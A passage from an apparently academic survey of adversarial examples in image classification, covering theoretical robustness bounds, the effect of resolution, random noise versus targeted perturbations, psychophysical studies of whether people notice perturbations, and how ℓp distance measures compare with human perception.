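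Setting that share to 1% gives *c* = 1.63. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changing 366 of the 50,176 pixels (0.7%) is then enough. At 32 by 32 pixels, changing 54 of the 1,024 (5.3%) is enough. Doubling the side of the picture doubles the number of pixels an attacker may need to change but quadruples the total, so the required proportion falls as resolution rises. The classifier that adds up all the values shows that no general bound can grow much more slowly than *s*. Dai and Gifford calculate that, at 224 by 224 pixels, 80% of the pictures in one of that classifier's two classes keep their label after any 17 changes to single colour values.

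Resolution also includes bit depth, the number of bits that store each value. With one bit per value, the smallest possible change turns black into white, so an attacker cannot spread a perturbation thinly, as finer levels allow. For colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, their formulas guarantee that an ℓ2 perturbation of 25.2 is enough to relabel more than 99% of any interesting class at 4 bits. This figure falls to 6.3 at 8 bits and 3.3 at 16 bits. As the bit depth rises further, it approaches 3.26 for pictures of any size.

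The theorem also covers people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels pictures on a monitor, with a record of past answers so that a repeated picture always gets the same label. They assume the person would leave at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled because they look like static. The labelled pictures then form an interesting class, and changing a few hundred pixels would turn nearly all of them into pictures the person would not label.

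The theorem does not imply that changing 366 pixels is enough to hide the panda in an ordinary photograph. A pixel can change from black to white, so a small number of changes may be plain to see. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which alters few pixels but is easy to recognise on top of a photograph or even static. The theorem also covers every possible picture that a person would label, and there are far more noisy versions of a recognisable picture than clean ones. Most labelled pictures are therefore probably so noisy that they are only just recognisable.

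### Photographs do not fill the cube

All the bounds so far are open to the objection that volume is the wrong measure if the images a classifier receives in practice occupy almost none of it. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that although most points of a high-dimensional region lie near its edge, natural images might all lie near its centre.

Shafahi and colleagues include this possibility in their theorem through the density of each class. Let *U* be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. If the classifier assigns the label of that class to at most half the cube, the chance that a random picture from the class is misclassified or lies within ε of another label is at least

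$$1 - U\,\big(1 - \Phi(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon)\big).$$

The guarantee disappears if *U* is large. Suppose every picture is static, with values spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 in "dark" pictures and from 0.5 to 1 in "bright" ones. Each class fills $2^{-n}$ of the cube, so *U* = $2^n$, which is about 10<sup>45,313</sup> at ImageNet size. At ε = 10 the factor in brackets is about 10<sup>−138</sup>, so the formula gives a huge negative number, which guarantees nothing. A robust classifier does exist here, since the rule that adds up all the values puts almost every picture about √*n*/4 from its boundary. At ImageNet size that distance is 97, which means changing every value by about 64 levels.

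In this example, the unstable share at any fixed ℓ2 distance falls towards zero as resolution rises, as Turnbull and Čevora predicted. It falls because the classes move apart in ℓ2 distance, not because balls have small volumes. The required change per value stays the same.

In the first theorem of *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that if some classifier is robust at radius ε on all but a small share δ of inputs, at least one class must be "concentrated", meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension *n*. Other researchers call such data "localised", which is less confusing because concentration of measure is almost the reverse and concerns the points around a large set. The theorem holds because a robustly labelled picture lies at least ε inside the region of its label, and in high dimensions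 that interior is a tiny part of the region's volume. Reducing every length in a shape by 1% leaves 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of its volume, which for CIFAR-10 is about 4 × 10<sup>−14</sup>.

Concentration alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. The second theorem also requires that little of any class lies within 2ε of the sets where the other classes are concentrated. A robust classifier can then assign each label to every point within ε of the set where that class is concentrated, apart from small overlaps. Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere where the density of one class grows without limit near a point. The corresponding bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing in this example, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

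*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a model that shows why classes need distance between them. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, and the flat boundary runs halfway between the two centres. If the centres are only 0.1 apart and *n* is 10,000, the balls look almost identical, but by the paper's formulas the classifier mislabels at most about two points in a million. All but about two in a million also lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so nearly every input is vulnerable to a small perturbation even though the classifier is almost perfectly accurate and each class occupies very little volume.

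Pal and colleagues infer that natural images must be concentrated, because people recognise them robustly. This is plausible, but it assumes that human vision is robust at the distance in question. Their theorem also gives no general method for finding a robust classifier. Researchers have to measure actual datasets to find out whether real classes are far enough apart.

### What happens when trained networks get larger pictures

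Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of resolution by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a *b*-by-*b* block of identical pixels. They prove that this does not significantly change the limits on robustness. If every classifier on the original digits is vulnerable at distance ε with some probability, every classifier on the enlarged digits is vulnerable at distance *b*ε with the same probability, and the converse also holds. One half of the proof uses a classifier for the enlarged digits that averages each block and passes the result to a classifier for the originals. Averaging shrinks the length of any perturbation by at least a factor of *b*. The enlarged image also has *b* times the ℓ2 length of the original, so the relative change is the same.

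With ordinary training, networks trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool than a network trained on the originals. After adversarial training, however, the distances at which the networks failed roughly doubled each time the side of the picture doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are less tightly concentrated than the digits.

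In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) offer an explanation for the failure of ordinary training. Data with thousands of coordinates may vary in only a few independent directions around each example. Their estimates of this intrinsic dimension, by three methods, range from 13 to 38 for MNIST and from 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. A network can learn from training examples where the boundary should be along those directions, but it learns little about the thousands of others. In their model, each cluster of data has a small random offset in the unused directions, and a two-layer network learns weights that respond to it. These weights do no harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can exploit them. Haldar, Xing and Song prove that the size of the perturbation needed to fool such a network shrinks as the number of unused directions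 grows, and tends to zero in the ℓ∞ norm. They warn against training on images whose extra resolution adds no useful detail, which contradicts Turnbull and Čevora's advice.

A classifier's boundary can also pass close to the data because the classifier relies on a weak cue. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes pictures that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical pictures and darker by *a* in the horizontal ones, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly by total brightness. At 32 by 32 pixels with *a* equal to one level, its boundary is only 0.125 from each picture, and no linear classifier that gets every label right has a larger average distance. In a two-by-two version, a quadratic classifier can respond to the direction of the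 line, and fooling it takes a change that visibly alters the line.

Enlarged digits contain no new detail, so they are a poor substitute for photographs taken at higher resolution. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled high-resolution images down to a series of smaller sizes, so that the content stayed the same. As resolution rose, the networks, including some built for robustness, became easier to fool, and the smallest distortion that achieved a given success rate fell steadily. This happened even though the volume occupied by each class shrank exponentially, which undermines the assumptions behind the bounds for the cube and might have made robust classification easier. *BlackboxBench* (2023) also reports that ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet were less successful on smaller images.

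Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a *chosen* wrong label took only a slightly larger perturbation than forcing any wrong label, and that this difference also shrank as resolution rose. The formula for the cube gives a similar result. A label that fills a thousandth of the cube lies within a distance of 2.2 of 99% of all inputs, which at ImageNet size is about 1.4 levels per value. Since real images do not satisfy the formula's assumptions, the agreement does not prove that geometry is the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the data or from the design of neural networks, but their results do not support higher resolution as a defence.

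### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

Classifiers cope well with random noise even though so many inputs lie close to a label change, because the effects of random changes mostly cancel, as they do in a linear score. Where the boundary is flat and a distance ρ away, random noise in *n* dimensions needs a length of about ρ√*n* to have a fair chance of crossing it, while a perturbation aimed straight at it needs only a length of ρ. Fawzi and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √*n*. The value of √*n* is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

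For the classifier that adds up all the values, an attacker who chooses the direction of a perturbation of length 0.5 can change the label on 92% of ImageNet-sized pictures drawn uniformly at random. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction changes the label on about 0.14% of them.

Sutton and colleagues measured the difference on trained networks. For three datasets (CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST's clothing pictures and a set of German traffic signs), they trained a separate network for each pair of classes. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with a thousand labels. They ran a gradient-based attack on each image and recorded the length of the smallest label-changing perturbation it found. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that length and checked whether any caused an error. The table gives their results on test images,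 with medians over pairs of classes for the first three datasets. The last three columns cover only the images on which the attack succeeded.

| Test images | Attack succeeds | Noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
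| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 2,000 attempts with noise up to twice the length of the attack caused an error on fewer than one in 500 vulnerable images. On ImageNet, where images have 49 times as many values, even noise up to ten times as long almost never caused an error.

The flat-boundary model predicts much lower rates than these, however. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and a distance ε away, a random point from a ball of radius δ crosses it with probability at most

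$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

If the boundary were flat, noise ten times as long as the attack would change a CIFAR-10 image's label about once in ten million attempts. Two thousand attempts per image should therefore succeed on at most one image in 5,000, but they succeeded on 41%. For ImageNet, the formula gives about 10<sup>−329</sup>, while the observed rates were 1.4% and 2.5%. The boundary near these images must often be curved, or closer than the attack found. Sutton and colleagues searched along only one direction for each image, so some of their attacks were probably longer than necessary. The flat-boundary model explains why noise is much weaker than an attack, but it overestimates the difference.

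These results complicate Turnbull and Čevora's wish that an input picked at random be unlikely to be unstable. One cannot check this by adding random noise to each input and seeing whether the label changes. On CIFAR-10, a test using noise twice as long as the attack would class nearly all the vulnerable images as stable. Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST that adding noise to the training images does little against attacks. Sutton and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where the noise also lowered accuracy sharply.

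## Measuring which perturbations people can see

The share of inputs that count as unstable depends on ε, and researchers usually choose a limit such as 8/255 because people supposedly cannot see a change that small. Turnbull and Čevora base their minimum size on the same assumption. Experiments can test it, using methods that psychologists have had since the nineteenth century.

### How psychologists define a threshold

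Psychophysics is the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In one of its standard tasks, two-alternative forced choice, an observer sees an original picture and an altered copy in random order and has to pick the altered one, guessing if necessary. An observer who sees no difference still picks correctly half the time, so the chance level is 50%. With three pictures to choose from, it would be 33%.

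Repeating the task with changes of different sizes gives a curve called the psychometric function, which usually has the form

$$\psi(s) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\,F(s).$$

Here *s* is the size of the change, ψ(*s*) is the share of correct answers, γ is the chance level, and λ is a small allowance for slips such as pressing the wrong key. The curve *F* is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. Suppose that, for one observer and one picture, *F*(*s*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s* − 6)/1.5</sup>), where *s* is measured in brightness levels, and that the observer makes no slips.

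| Change in levels | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

The curve rises smoothly, so the change does not suddenly become visible at any one size. Researchers therefore choose a rate of correct answers by convention and define the threshold, or just noticeable difference, as the size at which the curve reaches that rate. With two alternatives the rate is often 75%, halfway between chance and a perfect score, which gives a threshold of 6 grey levels here. A rate of 60% would give 4 levels, and 90% would give 8. A change below the threshold can still affect the answers, since this observer is right 60% of the time at 4 levels and guessing would give 50%.

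In a yes/no task, the observer sees a single picture and decides whether someone has altered it. The share of altered pictures that people flag (the hit rate, *H*) then means little without the share of unaltered pictures that they also flag (the false-alarm rate, *A*). Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity,

$$d' = z(H) - z(A),$$

where *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. Suppose people flag 42% of altered pictures. If they also flag 10% of unaltered ones, *d'* is 1.08, and under the theory's usual assumptions they would pick the altered picture out of a pair 78% of the time. If they flag 40% of unaltered ones, *d'* is only 0.05, and they would be right 51% of the time.

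The threshold also depends on the picture. In contrast masking, one pattern hides another of similar scale and orientation in the same place, so noise that is obvious against a clear sky can disappear in grass. The eye is most sensitive to patterns of medium coarseness, and any pattern looks finer from farther away. An ℓ∞ limit allows the same maximum change in every pixel, regardless of these effects. An observer has to notice the perturbation in only one spot, so whether it is visible may depend on the smoothest part of the picture.

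### Four meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers that call a perturbation imperceptible may be answering any of four questions:

- Can people tell the altered picture from the original when they see both?
- Can they recognise an altered picture on its own?
- Does the altered picture look unnatural to them?
- Do they give it a different label?

The answers can differ for the same picture. A recoloured background wall in a photograph is obvious next to the original, but a viewer who never saw the original may not suspect a change. Conversely, an untouched photograph can look unnatural because of poor lighting or low resolution. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered MNIST digits are visibly noisy but still readable.

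A just noticeable difference measured with pairs shows only how large a change must be for people to tell the two pictures apart. This test is usually stricter than necessary for an attacker who uploads a picture to a website, since visitors have no original for comparison. Asking whether people would still give the picture the same label is the least strict test for most photographs, because people can still recognize a panda when the noise is well above the level they can see.

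### Detection rates at fixed limits

Three recent studies measured how often people detect perturbations at limits common in this field. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) tested perturbations meant to prevent an image generator from learning someone's face from a few photographs. For each limit, 26 volunteers saw 30 pairs of faces, each an original beside its altered copy, and either chose the one they thought was altered or answered that the two were the same. They chose correctly in 35% of pairs at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255.

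Xu and colleagues treat 35% accuracy as chance for a task with three answers, and conclude that changes of 4/255 are indistinguishable in practice. But the two pictures always differed, so "same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, while one who always guessed between the two pictures would score about 50%. The 35% could mean that people saw no changes, answered "same" for 30% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. It could also mean that they saw the change in 35% of the pairs and answered "same" for the rest. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone, or from the paper's z-scores (−0.39, 0.28 and 1.23), which are close to what one gets by converting the accuracies with the normal distribution.

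Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people recruited online pictures of birds, one at a time, and asked whether each picture was perturbed. Each person judged ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and four perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of 50 pictures. Before starting, they saw a heavily perturbed picture and a barely perturbed one, each with an unaltered picture for comparison.

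The participants almost always missed the smallest changes. They flagged most altered pictures at 4/255 and above, and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful adversarial examples.

That conclusion may be too strong for someone who sees a picture only once. Each bird appeared five times, so participants could compare each picture with versions they remembered. Four in five pictures were also altered, so anyone who came to expect noise would be right more often. A person who flagged every picture would have a hit rate of 100% at every size and be right on 80% of all pictures.

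*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a much lower rate for attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when the perturbation limit was 16/255 and 27.4% when it was 8/255. They also wrongly flagged more of the clean pictures at 8/255, so the drop from 42% to 27.4% understates how much harder the task became.

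| Pictures and task | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original and copy side by side | – | – | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Birds, one picture at a time | almost always missed | mostly missed | over half | over 80% | – |
| Pictures altered to mislead vision-language models, one at a time | – | – | – | 27.4% | 42% |

### Why the rates disagree

At 8/255, detection ranges from 27.4% to over 80%. People did better with single birds than with pairs of faces, which is surprising because comparing a picture with its original should be easier than judging it alone. The repeated birds and the high share of altered pictures probably explain some of the difference. The option to answer "same" in the face study might also explain some of it, because it let unsure volunteers avoid guessing.

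The pictures differ too. Birds often appear against sky or blurred leaves, which have little texture to mask the noise, while the faces were high-resolution photographs. This explanation fits what psychologists know about masking, but none of the three studies tested it by putting the same noise on different kinds of pictures.

The shape of the noise affects how visible it is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* compares four attacks at the same perturbation limit, 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and had to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two.

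These figures are not detection rates, because participants had to select exactly half the pictures, believing that exactly half were perturbed, when in fact all of them were. The four percentages therefore had to average about 50%, however visible the noise was. The experiment does show that perturbations with the same ℓ∞ limit can look very different. A limit of 16/255 allows both a coarse pattern of blotches and fine grain that follows the texture of the picture.

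Viewing conditions add more variation. A laboratory can fix the size of the picture and the distance to the screen, but in an online study one participant may use a large monitor and another a small laptop, so the same 8/255 perturbation produces different images on their retinas.

### Attacks without a pixel limit

Some attackers don't limit the change in each pixel. They recolour a picture or have an image generator redraw it, and hope that the result still looks like an ordinary photograph. An ℓp limit can't show whether it does, so researchers have to ask people. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, reviewed papers on such attacks and found that many did not evaluate image quality, while others used automatic measures that predict human judgements poorly.

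*SCOOTER* is a procedure for testing these attacks on people. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, mixed together, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six more pictures served to catch inattentive participants. If *R*(*x*) is the rating of a picture *x*, an attack that turns *x* into *x'* counts as imperceptible with tolerance Δ when

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R(x)]\,\big| \le \Delta.$$

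Fazlija and colleagues set Δ to 0.2 based on how much the average rating of the real photographs varied across millions of random groups of participants drawn from their first three experiments. The tolerance therefore reflects how noisy the ratings are, and isn't based on a measurement of how large a difference in rating would make a viewer suspicious.

In an ordinary significance test, the starting assumption is that there is no difference, so a small or careless study could fail to detect a difference and make any attack look imperceptible. *SCOOTER*'s equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than 0.2, and the researcher has to collect enough evidence to reject it.

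Each of the 346 people who completed the study rated one of six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours, and three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The attacks targeted a network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255.

| Attack | Method | Pictures that fooled the network | Altered pictures, mean rating | Real pictures, mean rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
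| cAdv | recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | recolours regions | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DA | diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Even the smallest gap, for AdvPP, is more than five times the tolerance. Fazlija and colleagues describe the failed tests as significant evidence that the attacks are perceptible, which isn't quite right, since failing to prove equivalence does not prove a difference. Their data still support the conclusion, because the relevant p-values all round to 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

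The result may not extend to ordinary viewers. Participants knew that some pictures were modified, and before the main task they had to identify the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Of the 599 people invited, 117 failed that check. Some were probably inattentive, but the check also removes people who are bad at noticing alterations. The attacks may also have needed larger changes to fool the robust target network than to fool an ordinary one, as Fazlija and colleagues suggest.

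The real photographs received lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA studies than in the others. When altered pictures are harder to spot, people seem to become suspicious of the real ones too. Whether people accept a picture as unmodified therefore depends partly on the other pictures shown with it.

An average can also hide obvious failures. Suppose real photographs have a mean rating of 1. If 95% of an attack's pictures have the same mean rating and the other 5% are blatantly altered and get −2, the attack's overall mean is 0.85, which is 0.15 below that of real photographs. With enough participants, the attack would pass at a tolerance of 0.2.

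### Influence below the threshold

The psychometric function suggests that a perturbation people cannot see can still affect them, since their answers differ from chance well below the threshold. Two experiments tested whether adversarial perturbations shift people's choices in the same direction that the perturbations were built to push a network.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise to cut short further visual processing. The participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations came from an attack on ten networks at once, each with an extra layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze.

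A perturbation can cause errors just by degrading the picture, so the experiment needed a control. Elsayed and colleagues flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the unflipped ones succeeded on 57% to 89%.

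People were less accurate with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise. This was true for 22 of 35 participants with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane with noise that pushed networks towards "dog", and have to answer "cat" or "dog". On average, people chose the noise's target label more than half the time, so the perturbation did more than make the picture harder to recognise.

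Elsayed and colleagues made this noise large enough to notice, with a limit of 32 levels, or 40 when neither label was correct. They also report that people with unlimited time generally gave the right label, so the experiment concerns visible noise that misleads people in a hurry.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the noise to between 2 and 16 levels. They also report what appears to be the 2018 experiment, with the same number of people in each group, and give an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with flipped noise.

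Their new experiments used pairs of images. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette. The noise in one copy pushed networks towards "cat", and the noise in the other pushed them towards a different wrong label, such as "truck". Some participants had to pick the more cat-like omelette in one block of trials and the more truck-like one in the next. Both copies stayed on the screen until they answered. Since the photograph was the same in both copies and had nothing to do with either label, only the noise could systematically guide the choice.

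At a limit of 2 levels, participants chose the copy that the noise favoured on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The human figure is what one would expect if the noise determined the choice on 4% of trials and participants guessed at random on the rest. Distinguishing 52% from 50% takes around 2,400 trials at the usual standard of significance. With 389 people answering many questions each, the effect was statistically reliable (p = 0.002), and it grew with the size of the noise.

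Asking both questions about the same pair also rules out the possibility that people merely preferred the sharper or less distorted copy, since they would then choose the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks. In a separate task with single pictures, participants rarely gave the wrong label even at 16 levels, so they usually still recognized the omelette as an omelette. The same perturbation can therefore affect which copy people judge more cat-like without changing what they think the picture shows.

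These experiments did not establish that the influence was unconscious. Veerabadran and colleagues report how far noise of 2 levels biased people's choices, but not how often people could tell an altered picture from a clean one. Many people would probably miss the difference, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants mostly missed changes of that size, but those participants saw different pictures in a different task. Someone comparing two pictures of an omelette for as long as they like may notice a faint texture and base their answer on it.

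An older dispute concerns how much agreement between people and networks means. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often anticipate the labels that networks give to strange pictures, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and pictures. In their view, participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

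That criticism concerned obviously strange pictures. The experiment with paired copies avoids part of it because both copies show the same omelette. People still had to choose between two options, so they could have made educated guesses. But the noise was much smaller, and for a guess to change with the question, something in the noise must still look slightly more like one class than the other.

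Veerabadran and colleagues also found that the structure of the noise affects how much it influences people's choices. At a limit of 16 levels, they compared noise made with convolutional networks to noise made with self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. Participants more often chose the picture with self-attention noise, which contained more edges, as the better example of the target class. Two perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in how much they influence people's choices, as well as in how visible they are.

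### What a single ε can stand for

A perceptibility threshold depends on the picture, the noise pattern, the task, the observer and the chosen detection rate, but computational instability, as Turnbull and Čevora define it, allows only one threshold. Changing the detection rate alone can double the threshold. For pairs of faces, linear interpolation between the results puts 50% correct at about 6/255 and 75% correct at about 12/255.

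Suppose one kind of noise becomes noticeable at 3 levels in a photograph of clear sky and at 12 levels in a photograph of dense grass. If ε is 3, every perturbation of that kind within the limit is at or below the threshold in both photographs, but the test leaves out many changes to the grass that people would also miss. If ε is 12, the test includes those changes but also allows plainly visible noise in the sky. An ε that varies with the picture would avoid this compromise, but it requires a reliable model of visibility.

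If a perturbation within ε = 1/255 changes a classifier's label, viewers would probably overlook that perturbation, judging by the survey with birds. At 8/255, the same claim needs evidence about the particular pictures and noise. Passing a test at 8/255 does not show that a classifier withstands every change people overlook, because moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can alter values along a sharp edge by 200 levels, and hardly anyone would notice.

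Researchers can compare two classifiers on the same pictures with the same limit ε, such as 8/255, whether or not people can see the perturbations. Calling the perturbations "imperceptible" adds a claim about people, and these studies offer little support for that claim on CIFAR-10. The birds were 224 by 224 pixels and the faces were high-resolution photographs, whereas a CIFAR-10 picture is 32 by 32 and has to be enlarged before anyone can see it properly. Enlarging turns each altered pixel into a visible block, and experiments on larger photographs don't show how often people would notice it.

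## Distance measures compared with human judgement

Choosing a limit such as 8/255 also means choosing a way to measure distance, in this case the ℓ∞ norm. Few researchers justify that choice with evidence about human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured their attacks with an ℓp norm. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

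### The same change under different norms

If a perturbation changes *s* colour values by the same amount *a*, its ℓp size is

$$\|r\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}.$$

For ℓ∞ this is *a*, however many values change. The table converts a change of 8/255 in every colour value to the other norms.

| Norm | 32 × 32, colour | 224 × 224, colour |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 4,722 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
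| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 |

A robustness guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in another. A perturbation of *n* values has an ℓ2 length of at most √*n* times its ℓ∞ size, so a CIFAR-10 classifier that is robust at ℓ2 radius 1.74 is also robust at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Conversely, robustness at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ2 radius of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual limit of 0.5, because an attacker under ℓ2 can concentrate the whole perturbation in one value.

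Which of two classifiers looks more robust can depend on the choice of norm. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design against different attacks and tested each network on all of them. One of the attacks warps images by moving pixels slightly, without changing their colours much.

| Trained against | Unaltered pictures | ℓ∞ up to 8/255 | ℓ2 up to 1 | Small warps | Recolouring |
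|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| small warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks scores almost ten points higher than the one trained against ℓ2 attacks when both face ℓ∞ attacks, but almost thirty points lower when both face ℓ2 attacks. The network trained against warps scores highest of the four under warps, but does almost as badly as an ordinary network under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks.

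Small shifts and rotations are a problem for every norm, because they can produce large distances while barely changing how a picture looks. For example, if a 224-by-224 colour picture has a dark left half and a light right half, 200 levels apart, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes a single column of 672 values. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.78 and the ℓ2 distance is 20.3, both larger than the distances from adding 8/255 to every value. The ℓ1 distance is only 527 because most of the picture stays the same, but it would be much larger for a detailed photograph, which has edges nearly everywhere.

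Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured the changes to two CIFAR-10 images after slight shifts and rotations that made a network classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the change had an ℓ2 norm of at least 15.83 and an ℓ∞ norm of at least 0.87. Its ℓ1 norm must therefore be at least 15.83², or about 250, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. All four figures are far above the usual limits, yet the images look much the same as before.

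Two very different pictures can also be close under a norm. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that differ in 91 pixels, with an ℓ1 distance of 19.9 and an ℓ2 distance of 3.21. Moving all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25 towards mid-grey leaves it readable, but puts it at an ℓ1 distance of 196 and an ℓ2 distance of 7 from the original. Under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, the 7 is therefore closer to the 9 than to a greyer copy of itself. Only under ℓ∞ is the grey copy closer, at 0.25 compared with 0.996 for the 9. Goodfellow uses a similar comparison to argue that ℓ∞ is better for deciding which pictures share a label, though he adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better in other examples. This is a reasonable argument for using ℓ∞, but it doesn't address whether people can see the change.

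### Testing every norm at once

Sen and colleagues wanted to know whether any ℓp norm at all fits what people notice. They put the assumption behind most attacks into a precise form:

$$\exists\, p \;\; \forall x_0 \;\; \exists\, r(x_0): \quad \text{people notice } x \text{ as different from } x_0 \iff \|x - x_0\|_p \ge r(x_0).$$

"People" here means an imaginary observer with the median perception of the population. The hypothesis is fairly permissive, because each original picture *x*<sub>0</sub> may have its own threshold *r*(*x*<sub>0</sub>). Only the norm has to be the same for all pictures.

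Two predictions follow. First, if we change one picture in various ways, stopping each time when the change becomes just noticeable, all the resulting pictures should be equally far from the original under the right norm. Testing this requires choosing *p* first. The second prediction can be tested without choosing *p*. A perturbation that changes *s* values by exactly *a* levels each has size *a* *s*<sup>1/*p*</sup>, so two perturbations with the same *s* and *a* are the same size for every *p*. Perturbations with the same *s* should therefore become noticeable at the same *a*.

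The experiment used a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels (268,203 colour values). For each animal there were ten kinds of perturbation:

- one red value, either in the centre or at a random place;
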